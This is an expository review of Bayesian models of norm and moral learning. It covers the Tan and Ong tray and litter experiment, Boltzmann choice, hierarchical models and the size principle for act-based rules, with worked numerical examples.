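# Bayesian models of learning norms and moral theories from few observations

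## The inference problem and the Bayesian answer

A norm is a rule that the members of a group expect one another to follow, whether or not anyone has stated it. Norms include obligations, which require an act, such as returning a tray after a meal, and prohibitions, which forbid one, such as dropping litter. People learn many norms without instruction, often after watching a handful of strangers. They learn how much others care about family, friends and people they have never met in much the same way. Cognitive scientists and computer scientists have built Bayesian models to explain how so little evidence can be enough. In these models, the learner starts with a set of candidate rules or values, works out how well each would explain what other people did, and shifts its belief towards the better explanations. Bayes' theorem determines how far the belief should shift.

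### Why a few acts leave the question open

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, begin with a visitor to a cafeteria in an unfamiliar country. The cafeteria has a tray-return station at the far end of the room but no sign about using it. One diner carries a tray to the station. The country may have a norm of returning trays, or this diner may just like a tidy table or have been heading that way to the door. Then another diner leaves a tray behind, and a bystander loudly scolds that diner. The rebuke looks like good evidence of a norm, though a fussy person might scold strangers even where no norm exists.

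Watching more people weakens only some of these explanations. If ten diners in a row return their trays, chance and one person's quirk become poor explanations, but a norm and a widespread fondness for tidiness both predict this result.

The same problem arises with values. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) study the binary dictator game, in which one player chooses between two fixed splits of money and the other receives the result. They use it because it is the simplest choice that can show how someone values another person's payoff, but a player may still pick a given split out of generosity, guilt, a wish to come out ahead, or indifference. Dividing a fixed sum is even more ambiguous, because every coin given away also narrows the gap between the players, so an observer cannot tell altruism from a dislike of inequality.

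### Bayes' rule

A Bayesian learner holds several explanations at once and gives each a degree of belief. Take two hypotheses, $H_1$ (there is a tray norm) and $H_2$ (there is none), and some observed behaviour $D$. In its odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, the learner's relative belief in the two hypotheses before the evidence. The fraction before it is the ratio of their likelihoods, where a likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two fractions gives the posterior odds, the relative belief after the evidence, which become the prior odds for the next observation. With more than two hypotheses, the rule is usually written as posterior belief being proportional to likelihood times prior, as in *Mental Models of Causal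 Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026).

Some invented numbers illustrate the rule in the cafeteria example. Suppose the visitor starts at even odds, and thinks that 80% of diners would return their trays under a norm and 30% without one. The first return moves the odds to 8 to 3 in favour of a norm. The diner who leaves a tray multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, to 16 to 21, slightly against. If 30% of bystanders would scold an offender where the norm exists and only 2% where it does not, the rebuke multiplies the odds by 15, to about 11 to 1 in favour. The rebuke shifts the odds more than the two diners' behaviour did because it would be so rare without a norm.

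Weak evidence can also add up, because the likelihood ratios multiply. A pedestrian holding on to a piece of litter is weak evidence of a ban on littering, since most people would hold on to it anyway. But if the ban makes that behaviour even 1.05 times as likely, seeing 173 pedestrians do it independently raises the odds of a ban more than 4,000-fold. Real learners may not accumulate evidence this way. *NormGym* (2026), a test of how agents built on language models learn norms by interacting, describes one agent that saw 173 compliant moves at odds with its belief but dropped the belief only after breaking the norm itself. Across the agents tested, beliefs improved most after their own violations and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching and first-hand experience.

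The hypothesis space is the set of rules or values that the learner can consider. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) defines it broadly, as every state of knowledge the learner could reach under any possible stream of experience. The learner can never come to believe a hypothesis outside this space. A visitor whose space does not include "only the young return trays" will attribute the pattern to something else, however many diners they watch.

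The prior is the learner's initial belief about which hypotheses in the space are likely, and it can be wrong. Stanley and colleagues had people both make choices in dictator games and predict other people's choices. Participants correctly expected self-interest to dominate. They also expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but on average people's choices showed the opposite. Observation can correct such an error, but it takes longer when the learner holds the belief more firmly.

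### From values to acts

To work out a likelihood, the learner needs some account of how a person's values turn into behaviour. Assuming that people always do what they most want will not work, because a single slip would then rule out the true hypothesis for good. Most models use the Boltzmann choice rule instead, also known as the softmax or Luce rule. It makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its value:

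$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,U(a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,U(a'))}$$

Here $U(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person choosing, and the sum runs over all the available options. $\beta$ sets how reliably people pick what they value. When it is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they get closer to always taking the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that the rule is widely used in psychology, economics and AI. They also show that, of all the ways of choosing whose average result is within a set distance of the best, the Boltzmann rule is the most random and so requires the fewest assumptions about the person.

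The formula can also be derived from a consistency requirement. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their values, regardless of the other options, and that better options are always more likely to be chosen. With three or more options, the odds of $a$ over $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ over $b$ times the odds of $b$ over $c$. Adding value differences must therefore multiply the odds, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials.

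For example, the chooser in a dictator game can keep 3 and leave 1 for the other player, or keep 2 and leave 4. There are three possible choosers: one who cares only about their own payoff, an altruist who counts the other's payoff as much as their own, and one who feels guilt equal to any amount by which their payoff exceeds the other's. We set $\beta$ to 1.

| Chooser | Value of (3, 1) | Value of (2, 4) | Probability of choosing (2, 4) |
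|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Altruist | 4 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Guilty when ahead | 1 | 2 | 0.73 |

If the chooser takes (2, 4), the odds of altruist over selfish rise by a factor of 3.3, and three choices like it would raise them 35-fold. The odds of altruist over guilty rise by a factor of only 1.2. The learner can tell those two apart better with a different choice, such as one between (3, 3) and (2, 5). The altruist prefers to give there and the guilty chooser does not, because nobody was ahead to begin with, so a gift favours altruism by 2.7 to 1. A learner that sees only one kind of situation may never separate two motives, however many choices it observes, which is why Stanley and colleagues drew their payoffs at random from a grid that allows 625 different games.

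The result in this example also depends heavily on $\beta$. A single gift favours altruist over selfish by nearly 150 to 1 when $\beta$ is 5, but by only about 1.2 to 1 when it is 0.1. So when a model learns from very few acts, it does so partly because of an assumption that people are reliable.

The rule has known faults. Suppose a diner is indifferent between returning a tray and leaving it, so that each has a probability of one half. If a second, identical rack is placed next to the first and counted as a separate option, the formula gives a two-thirds chance of a return, even though the extra rack should not make a return more likely. Pitis accepts that the consistency requirement breaks down when options are similar or correlated. Jeon and colleagues point out that the learner usually has to guess which options a person was choosing between, and that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.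 For example, the learner might conclude that a diner decided against using a tray station that the diner never noticed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about learning what people want from their comparisons of AI outputs, argues that a fixed $\beta$ treats every departure from a person's values as uniform noise, when people often err in one particular direction. More data will not average out a shared bias, and the learner may mistake it for a value.

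### Learning the general pattern first

So far the learner has treated each cafeteria as if it had never seen another. Experience in other cafeterias should help, and hierarchical Bayesian models can use it because they infer particular facts and the general pattern behind them at the same time.

Kemp and colleagues explain the idea with bags of marbles, an example they take from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In a small version, a learner draws four marbles from each of three bags, and the four from each bag are all the same colour. One general hypothesis is that every bag is uniform, either all black or all white with equal chance. The other is that every bag holds an even mixture of the two colours. Drawing four black marbles has a probability of 1/2 if bags are uniform and 1/16 if they are mixed, so the draws from each bag favour uniformity by 8 to 1. The draws from all three bags together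 favour it by 512 to 1.

Now the learner opens a fourth bag and draws one black marble. That draw is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds don't change. If the learner began at even odds, the probability that the next marble from this bag is black is about 99.9%. Without the evidence from the three earlier bags, it would be 75%.

In the full model, the learner estimates how uniform bags tend to be, how common each colour is across the stack, and what each bag contains, rather than choosing between two hypotheses. Kemp and colleagues ran the model on twenty uniform bags followed by a single draw from a new one. The expected share of marbles in the new bag matching that draw was 0.99, compared with 0.75 for a version that could not learn at the general level.

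General knowledge can come before particular knowledge. In one simulation, a model was given two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. It became fairly confident that bags in general are mixed but stayed uncertain about any single bag. On other data, the particular knowledge comes first. The way observations are spread across bags also matters. If every bag is uniform and a teacher can show 64 marbles, the best way to teach uniformity is to draw two from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags gives a lot of information about those two but little about the rest, and drawing one from each of 64 bags gives no evidence about uniformity.

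Replacing bags with cafeterias and marbles with diners shows how a traveller could learn a norm from one person. Someone who has seen a couple of diners in each of many cafeterias knows whether people in the same cafeteria tend to behave alike. If they do, one diner's behaviour in a new cafeteria is good evidence of the norm there. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) apply the same structure to values, so that each group has a typical pattern of concern and its members vary around it. They offer this model as an answer to the poverty of the stimulus, the gap between the little behaviour that children see and the general principles they end up with. The model also weakens the common complaint that modellers choose their priors to fit the data, because it learns part of the prior, though someone still has to specify the top level.

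The survey by Ambuehl and colleagues reports mixed evidence on whether people reason this way, and its experiments concern cause and effect, not norms. In some, participants used what they had learned about earlier objects to interpret thin evidence about a new one, much as a hierarchical model does. In another, after watching 50 trials, participants picked the right causal structure out of five no more often than chance. People tend to do better when they can intervene instead of only watching, and when strong prior knowledge guides them. A newcomer who is unwilling to test a rule by breaking it has only prior knowledge to help.

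### Rules and weights

Some of these models learn rules. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) define a norm as a function that takes an agent's history of behaviour and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it did not. The learner assumes that the same rules hold for everybody, so it can pool evidence from the acts of strangers. Acts that seem to go against a person's own interest are especially informative. Inferring the rules is difficult because they can be combined in many ways, and ten candidate rules already make 1,024 possible sets.

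Other models learn weights: how much a person values their own welfare, a cousin's, or a stranger's. These weights come in degrees and vary from person to person, which is why the group pattern is so useful for learning them. The evidence is how much a person will give up for someone else. If people choose reliably, someone who gives up 1 so that another can gain 3 values the other's welfare at a third of their own or more, and someone who refuses the same trade values it at a third or less. The division between models that learn rules and models that learn weights is not perfectly clean, since Oldenburg and Tan attach a penalty to breaking each norm, which an agent weighs against everything else it wants.

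Bayesian inference is one of several methods for finding norms. In its review of work on software agents, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists it alongside statistical analysis of behaviour patterns and plan recognition, which infers norms from sequences of actions.

Of the six Bayesian studies, four concern learning rules and two concern learning weights, and each group includes work with human answers and work in simulation. Among the studies of rules, Tan and Ong tested people's judgments about trays and litter, with one person acting and another looking on. An account of how moral rules get their scope addresses why people learn that an act is forbidden and not merely its outcome. The other two studies of rules use simulated agents. One identifies norms from compliance and violation in agent societies. In the other, Oldenburg and Tan place the learner in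 a Markov game, a model in which several agents, each with its own rewards, act step by step in a shared environment. Of the two studies of weights, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulate a learner who infers how others value people and then settles on its own values. The other estimates weights from answers to the Moral Machine, a website that asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare.

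## Inferring a norm from one act: the tray and litter experiment

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) found that three-year-olds inferred a norm from one action even when the adult they watched had given no sign, in words or behaviour, that a norm applied. Some of the children then enforced the norm on others. This leaves open whether people weigh such evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes, which Tan and Ong tested with adults. They asked some participants for the beliefs that go into Bayes' rule and others for the beliefs that should come out of it, then compared the two.

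### One actor and one judge

Tan and Ong proposed that people think of a norm as an influence that everyone in a setting shares, while desires differ from person to person. This assumption lets Oldenburg and Tan's simulated agents pool evidence from strangers.

The experiment used a minimal case with two people, an actor and a judge. The actor either complies with a possible norm or does not. If the actor does not comply, the judge, who saw the act, either objects or stays silent. The observer uses this behavior to infer three hidden facts: whether the norm exists ($N$), whether the actor wanted to act that way ($D_1$), and whether the judge wanted a different outcome ($D_2$). The judge's desire matters because an objection can get the outcome corrected, so someone who just hates litter might object even if there is no norm.

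In the tray scenario, Bailey eats at a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey, watching unnoticed, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the litter scenario, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy, also unnoticed, can ask Avery to pick it up. Tan and Ong used both an obligation and a prohibition because they expected people might respond differently to the two. They chose norms that are common but not universal so that participants would have some doubt about whether each norm applied.

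### What each model predicts when someone litters

Tan and Ong compared three causal models of how people might think norms work:

- In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their behaviour directly, for example because they expect disapproval.
- In the joint effect model, norms and desires both affect behaviour, but norms leave desires alone. Someone may want to drop the paper and hold on to it out of duty. Tan and Ong compare this to Kant's distinction between desire and duty.
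- In the desire mediation model, a norm affects behaviour only by changing what people want, as in Hume's view that desires are the only motives for action.

They also tested two reduced models. Acts depend only on desires in the desire-only model, and only on norms in the norm-only model.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the predictions differ. Suppose an observer is 75% sure that a street has a norm against littering before Avery drops a paper there. The observer thinks that 30% of pedestrians want to drop their paper if the norm exists, and 50% if it does not. Those who want to drop it do so 40% of the time under the norm and 80% of the time without it. Those who do not want to drop it do so through carelessness 10% of the time under the norm and 20% of the time without it.

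In the fully connected model, the probability of littering is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19 if the norm exists and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 if it does not. Seeing one person litter therefore lowers the probability that the norm exists from 75% to about 53%. In the joint effect model, the observer assumes that 35% of people, the average across the two cases, want to litter whether or not the norm exists. The probabilities of littering become 0.205 and 0.41, and belief in the norm drops only to 60%. In the desire mediation model, people with the same desire behave the same way whether or not the norm exists. On average, 54% of those who want to litter do so, as do 12% of those who don't want to. The probabilities of littering are then about 0.25 and 0.33, and belief in the norm drops to 69%.

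| Model | Belief in the norm after littering (75% before) | Belief that Avery wanted to litter (35% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 53% | 71% |
| Joint effect | 60% | 68% |
| Desire mediation | 69% | 71% |
| Desire-only | 75% | 71% |
| Norm-only | 53% | 35% |

Belief in the norm falls furthest in the fully connected model because littering is evidence against the norm in two ways. Under a norm, fewer people want to litter, and people are less likely to litter whatever they want. Each reduced model can revise only one of the two beliefs.

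Darcy's response is further evidence. If 40% of bystanders would object where the norm exists and 10% where it does not, an objection multiplies the odds that the norm exists by four. In the fully connected model, an objection from Darcy raises belief in the norm from 53% to 82%, while silence lowers it to 43%.

### Where the priors and likelihoods came from

Tan and Ong recruited 200 US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read both scenarios in random order. For each scenario, Tan and Ong randomly assigned each person to one of five conditions.

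| Condition | What participants judged | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | How likely the norm and each desire are, and how likely each desire is with and without the norm | 51 | 49 |
| B | How likely each act is, given a desire | 24 | 25 |
| C | How likely each act is, given that the norm does or does not exist | 25 | 25 |
| D | How likely each act is, given both | 51 | 50 |
| E | How likely the norm and each desire are, after seeing the acts | 49 | 51 |

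Tan and Ong took the priors and likelihoods from conditions A to D. They put these into each model, calculated the posteriors, and compared them with the answers from condition E.

This design largely answers the charge that Bayesian modellers tune their priors. Tan and Ong could not adjust the priors because one group of participants had supplied them, and a different group judged the posteriors for the same scenario. They still had some freedom in choosing which causal links to include, since they compared five models.

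No participant gave both a prior and a posterior for the same scenario, so the experiment tests whether average judgments fit together as Bayes' rule requires. It cannot show that any one person revises beliefs in that way.

### The results

In both scenarios, participants who had seen a violation thought a norm less likely than participants who had not yet seen any act. Belief in the norm rose again if the judge objected and fell if the judge said nothing. Judgments about desires moved in the same directions. Tan and Ong interpret the rise after an objection as a sign that people combine evidence from individuals in different roles, since the violation and the objection came from different people.

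The models' predictions correlated with participants' posterior judgments as follows:

| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desire-only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm-only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

The judgments used as model inputs also provided a separate test of the models' structure. In condition A, participants rated the desires differently depending on whether the norm existed, which counts against the joint effect model. In condition D, they expected the norm to change behaviour even when the person's desire stayed the same, which counts against the desire mediation model. Both differences were statistically significant in both scenarios. Tan and Ong concluded that people understand norms as affecting desires and also directly affecting behaviour, as in the fully connected model.

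The litter results support this conclusion. The fully connected model had the highest correlation, and the desire mediation model overestimated belief in the norm after someone littered and after a judge stayed silent, much as in the worked example. Tan and Ong suggest that prohibitions distinguish the models better because they tend to conflict with what people want.

### How far the evidence goes

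In the tray scenario, the fully connected model fit the posteriors worse than both of the models that the input judgments count against. Tan and Ong say that this scenario is hard to interpret, and suggest that participants varied widely in how they thought about norms. Averaged across the two scenarios, the fully connected model scores 0.939, only slightly above the joint effect model's 0.931, and that advantage comes entirely from the litter scenario.

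The desire-only model's result for trays is a bigger problem. Its correlation with participants' judgments was 0.944, as high as the fully connected model's, even though it has no link between the norm and behaviour, so observing an act cannot change the inferred probability of the norm. Half of the judgments the models had to predict were about desires, and these probably account for most of the tray correlation. If so, the high correlation is weak evidence about how people infer the norm itself.

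The correlations also rest on few data points, since condition E covers only eight quantities in each scenario. Four concern the actor's desire and the norm after compliance or violation, and four concern the judge's desire and the norm after an objection or silence. If we treat these as independent, a rough 95% interval around a correlation of 0.944 runs from 0.72 to 0.99, which includes the tray scores of all three complete models. For litter, the intervals around 0.934 and 0.828 also overlap heavily. Comparing the models on the same eight points would be a sharper test, but eight points are too few to separate the models well.

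Correlation also doesn't detect some kinds of error. If a model's estimates were always 20 percentage points higher than people's, the correlation would still be perfect.

The comparisons that count against the two rival models also have a weakness. Each participant in conditions A and D answered the same question with the norm present and with it absent, and seeing both versions may have encouraged people to give different answers.

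Finally, participants already knew the norms. Many were certain that the norm existed before they saw any act, which left little room for their belief to rise. For someone who is 95% sure, an act that doubles the odds only raises belief to about 97%. Participants also rated norms that were given to them in words, such as "People should return their trays after eating", so they never had to think of a rule themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people come to doubt a familiar norm than of how they discover an unfamiliar one. Tan and Ong recommended repeating it in an alien setting where participants would not know what to expect.

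### Later experiments with unfamiliar acts

The strongest later test is Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *What people learn from punishment* (2025). They wrote six stories about imaginary societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar. In one story, the authority can respond to "daxing" by taking away all, half or none of the offender's "jats". Participants rated how wrong the act was before and after learning how the authority responded. They also rated how much the authority cared about justice, how biased it was for or against the offender, and how selfish it was.

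In the model, the authority picks a response $p$ by the Boltzmann choice rule. Leaving out two scaling constants, the value of a response is:

$$U(p)=\alpha_{\text{target}}U_{\text{target}}(p)+\alpha_{\text{justice}}U_{\text{justice}}(p)+\alpha_{\text{self}}U_{\text{self}}(p)$$

$U_{\text{target}}$ is the harm to the offender, $U_{\text{self}}$ is the cost or benefit to the authority, and $U_{\text{justice}}$ is highest when the harm is proportional to the wrongness of the act. The $\alpha$ weights represent the authority's motives. The observer infers the weights and the wrongness of the act together, so a harsh punishment may mean that the act was very wrong or that the authority dislikes the offender.

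Participants' inferences depended on what they already believed about the authority, as the model predicts. In the first study, with 358 participants, when the story described an authority who cared about justice and gave no information about the act, punishment moved ratings of wrongness about 1.3 points further than inaction did on a seven-point scale. This gap was about 0.6 points smaller when the authority did not particularly care about justice. In a second study, people learned more about wrongness when an ally of the offender punished the act, or when a competitor let it go, because the relationship gave no motive for either response. Tan and Ong's judge had only one motive besides the norm, so their model had fewer ways to attribute an objection to something other than the norm.

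Radkani and colleagues fitted the model to five stories and used it to predict the sixth, then tested it with the same settings in two new studies with 535 and 361 participants. They compared it with simple regressions that predicted each belief from the harm to the offender, with or without how much the authority gained or lost.

| Change in belief about | Left-out story, first study | Two new studies | Better regression, new studies |
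|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Authority's bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The figure for selfishness is low in the first study because the authority, by design, neither lost nor gained anything by punishing. These correlations are a harder test than Tan and Ong's because they measure changes in belief. A model that starts from people's own priors can match their final beliefs well even if it predicts the changes poorly. The model's correlation for final beliefs about wrongness was 0.99. The first study also supplied 108 data points for each belief, compared with Tan and Ong's eight for each scenario.

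Tan and Ong's experiment is still a stricter answer than Radkani and colleagues' work to the objection that the priors are tuned to fit the data. Radkani and colleagues took the average of each prior from participants' ratings, but they fitted how certain the model's observers were, along with some other settings. Their defence is that the fitted settings also predicted new data.

In a fourth study, repeated evidence did not always bring people to agree. Participants read about an authority harshly punishing daxing on four consecutive days. People who began by believing daxing was wrong ended up agreeing with people who were unsure about daxing but trusted the authority. A third group began by believing daxing was harmless. After four punishments, this group still differed from the first by 2 points on how wrong daxing was. The two groups now also differed by 1.7 points on how much the authority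 cared about justice, though neither had started with a firm view of the authority. So an objection is good evidence of a norm only for observers who trust the person objecting.

The participants in all four studies were English-speaking adults in the United States. They reported beliefs about written stories, so the results don't show whether they would have acted on those beliefs.

### Other kinds of evidence

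People can also infer unstated constraints that apply to just two people. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, ask what observers conclude when a pair share one burrito, taking bites from the same end. Most people would guess that the two are close, unless the food truck had only one burrito left. In their model, the cost of an act is the physical effort plus the discomfort, and discomfort depends on intimacy $I$, which runs from 0 to 1:

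$$\text{discomfort}(a)=\text{risk}(a)\times(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\text{risk}(a)$ is how much the act exposes the two people to each other, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly discomfort fades as intimacy grows. A language model lists what else the pair could have done and rates each option, so researchers don't have to write the list by hand. Like Tan and Ong, they compared the full model with reduced versions, one without discomfort and one with only discomfort. They report that the model captured people's inferences about desires, physical surroundings and relationships across six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants. The observer in this model already knows the convention that sharing food is for intimates and uses it to infer the relationship, whereas Tan and Ong's observer has to infer the convention.

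Tan and Ong deliberately left out descriptive norms, meaning what most people do, because an observer can learn these by watching. They set aside the question of how people get from what is usual to what is required. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) found that information about common behaviour changes adults' views of what is moral. The effect was larger for fairness and conventions than for harm, and larger for views about what others should do than about what participants themselves should do. The participants came from online convenience samples.

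Obligations may also be easier to learn than prohibitions. In the multiplayer game in *Learning how to behave*, participants picked up norms from computer-controlled players, and a model of their learning showed that they learned active behaviours faster than omissions.

Not all the evidence favours Bayesian updating. *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions* reports experiments in which people learning a convention from one another varied their choices until they had gathered enough information, then settled on one option. A rule borrowed from research on how children learn grammar, which sets the switching point with no adjustable parameters, fitted their choices better than several alternatives, including Bayesian inference. However, the experiments measured choices over repeated encounters, and a person could hold graded beliefs and still commit to one option once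 they were sure enough.

Two studies come closer to the alien setting that Tan and Ong wanted. Participants in *NormGym* entered a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by. Fifty people each tried two norms, and each had 200 time steps to move around, watch others and see who was punished. *NormGym* reports only the best human result for each norm, because the aim was to check that the tasks were solvable. These best results averaged 88% for finishing the task without a violation, but they show little about how well most people would do.

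In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, 480 adults saw sample violations of a new rule among unfamiliar groups and judged whether the rule covered everyone or only some people. Their answers depended on the statistical pattern of the violations and on what they already knew about the kinds of groups involved.

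## Learning whether a rule forbids an act or an outcome

Someone can be sure that a norm exists without knowing what it covers. Suppose a parent scolds a child for letting the cat out. The rule may be that nobody should let the cat out, or that everyone should keep the cat in. Under the second rule, a child who watches the cat wander through a door that somebody else left open has also broken the rule. An act-based rule, like the first, forbids bringing about an outcome but not merely allowing it, while a consequence-based rule, like the second, forbids both.

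Much of everyday morality is act-based. Most people think it is wrong to break a promise, but few think it is wrong to fail to stop a stranger from breaking one. Children learn such distinctions without much help. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and young children in which parents rarely gave explicit instruction about moral rules, and when they did, it was mostly "no!" or "don't!". Even so, children as young as three have a subtle understanding of rules.

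### The argument for an innate moral grammar

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks children may be born with some of this knowledge. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, he argues that everyone develops an intuitive jurisprudence, an unconscious grasp of distinctions like those that lawyers draw. One example is the doctrine of double effect, which treats an intended harm as worse than one that is only foreseen. Mikhail argues that teaching, imitation, and other known forms of socialization cannot explain how children acquire this knowledge. His argument follows Noam Chomsky's claim that children must have an innate grammar because the sentences they hear do not settle which grammatical rules are correct.

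The argument is strongest when every case covered by one rule is also covered by another. Every scolding for letting the cat out fits both the act-based rule and the broader consequence-based rule, so no number of scoldings will contradict the broader one. To contradict it, a parent would have to tell a child who stood by while the cat walked out that this was fine, and parents have little reason to say so. A learner who drops a rule only when something contradicts it would therefore keep the broader rule for life. Since children do end up with act-based rules, they must bring something to the task that the evidence does not supply.

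This conclusion assumes that only a contradiction can count against a rule. But a Bayesian learner can lose confidence in a rule that nothing has contradicted if the evidence would be an unlikely coincidence under that rule.

### The size principle

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to argue that children can learn the distinction. It offers an alternative both to an innate moral grammar and to the view that emotional reactions produce such distinctions. The account relies on the size principle, which cognitive scientists had already used to explain how children learn what words mean, such as "dog", without anyone listing all the things that are not dogs.

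The principle follows from Bayes' rule and one assumption about where examples come from. Suppose that each example of a violation is a random, independent draw from all the cases that the true rule covers. If rule $h$ covers $|h|$ cases, any one of them has a probability of $1/|h|$ of being the example. The probability of $n$ examples that all fit the rule is then:

$$P(D\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

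If the examples fit both a narrow and a broad rule, the likelihood ratio in favour of the narrow one is:

$$\frac{P(D\mid h_{\text{narrow}})}{P(D\mid h_{\text{broad}})}=\left(\frac{|h_{\text{broad}}|}{|h_{\text{narrow}}|}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose there are 10 ways for a child to let the cat out, and 10 more cases in which the child just fails to stop it leaving. The act-based rule covers the first 10 cases and the consequence-based rule covers all 20. The child hears four scoldings, all for letting the cat out. These have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the act-based rule and 1 in 160,000 under the consequence-based rule, so they favour the act-based rule by $2^4$, or 16 to 1. A child who began at even odds would now be 94% sure of it. Mikhail's argument requires a counterexample to reject the consequence-based rule, but here the child learns from the absence of scoldings for standing by,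 since some would be expected if the parent cared about keeping the cat in.

If the parent scolded someone even once for letting the outcome happen, the learner would reach the opposite conclusion. The act-based rule gives that example a probability of zero, so a learner who trusts the parent's judgment would have to reject the rule.

*When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* recounts how Nichols and colleagues illustrate the principle with dice. Somebody rolls a hidden die eight times and gets 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1. A ten-sided die could produce this sequence, but a four-sided die is $(10/4)^8$, or about 1,500, times as likely to.

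### What people infer from a single violation

In experiments described in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), Nichols and colleagues tested the account by teaching people unfamiliar rules. Participants first saw examples of someone breaking a rule, then judged new cases. When every example showed someone causing the outcome, participants extended the rule to other acts that caused other outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome. They applied the rule to omissions only if the examples included omissions. The size principle predicts both results.

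How little evidence participants needed is harder to explain. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. With the numbers in the cat example, one scolding favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1, so a learner who started at even odds would be 67% sure.

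One way to close the gap is to assume that the consequence-based rule covers far more cases. At any moment a person is failing to prevent an enormous number of things, so perhaps the ratio should be 100 to 1 rather than 2 to 1. But the prediction then depends on how the learner counts omissions, and there is no obvious right way to count them. The other explanation is that participants expected the rule to be act-based before they saw any examples.

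### Whether people could learn the bias

If people do start with such a bias, Mikhail's argument applies to the bias itself. Ayars and Nichols considered whether the bias is innate, and proposed that people could learn it instead. Most rules people meet are act-based, so they come to expect the next one to be act-based too. This expectation is an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules are generally like. People could form it just as the learner in Kemp and colleagues' hierarchical model comes to believe that bags of marbles tend to be uniform.

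Ayars and Nichols tested whether experience with some rules changes what people expect of others:

- In the first study, participants learned either three consequence-based rules or three act-based rules, and then learned a new one. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule forbade allowing the outcome.
- In the second study, participants learned either one consequence-based rule or three. Those who had learned three were more likely to think that the new rule was consequence-based.
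- In the third study, participants read about laws that forbade either acts or accidents. A law that punishes people for accidents imposes strict liability, meaning that it does not matter whether they intended the result. Those who had read about the strict laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

A hypothetical example shows why learning three consequence-based rules should change a learner's expectations much more than learning one. Suppose a learner thinks that rules in this setting are either 90% act-based or 90% consequence-based, and a lifetime of act-based rules has put the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of the act-based pattern. The learner then gives the next rule an 11% chance of being consequence-based. Learning one consequence-based rule multiplies the odds of the consequence-based pattern by 9, but raises the chance that the next rule is consequence-based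 only to 17%. Learning three multiplies the odds by 729 and raises the chance to 80%.

These experiments are good evidence that people can change their expectations about rules within a single session, but weaker evidence about where the original expectation came from. A person could be born assuming by default that rules are act-based and still revise that assumption when evidence contradicts it. Ayars and Nichols claim only that their results support the idea that people might acquire the bias by learning. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to study learners who have met few rules, or who grew up with mostly consequence-based ones.

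It's also unclear how lopsided ordinary experience is. May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes, missed apologies and forgotten birthdays. May thinks Nichols's account can accommodate rules against these, but that a theory of moral learning should explain the broad rules as fully as the narrow ones.

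### Rules that bind only some people

The size principle applies to any pair of rules where one is a narrower version of the other, such as a parochial norm, which binds members of some groups but not others, and an inclusive norm, which binds everybody. Partington and colleagues give the example of the Mbuti, who, according to the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Many psychologists explain parochial norms by a built-in tendency to think in terms of groups. In studies by Roberts and colleagues, children aged 3 to 12 heard that a made-up people called Hibbles eat one kind of berry and that another, called Glerks, eat a different kind. Most of the children said that it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries.

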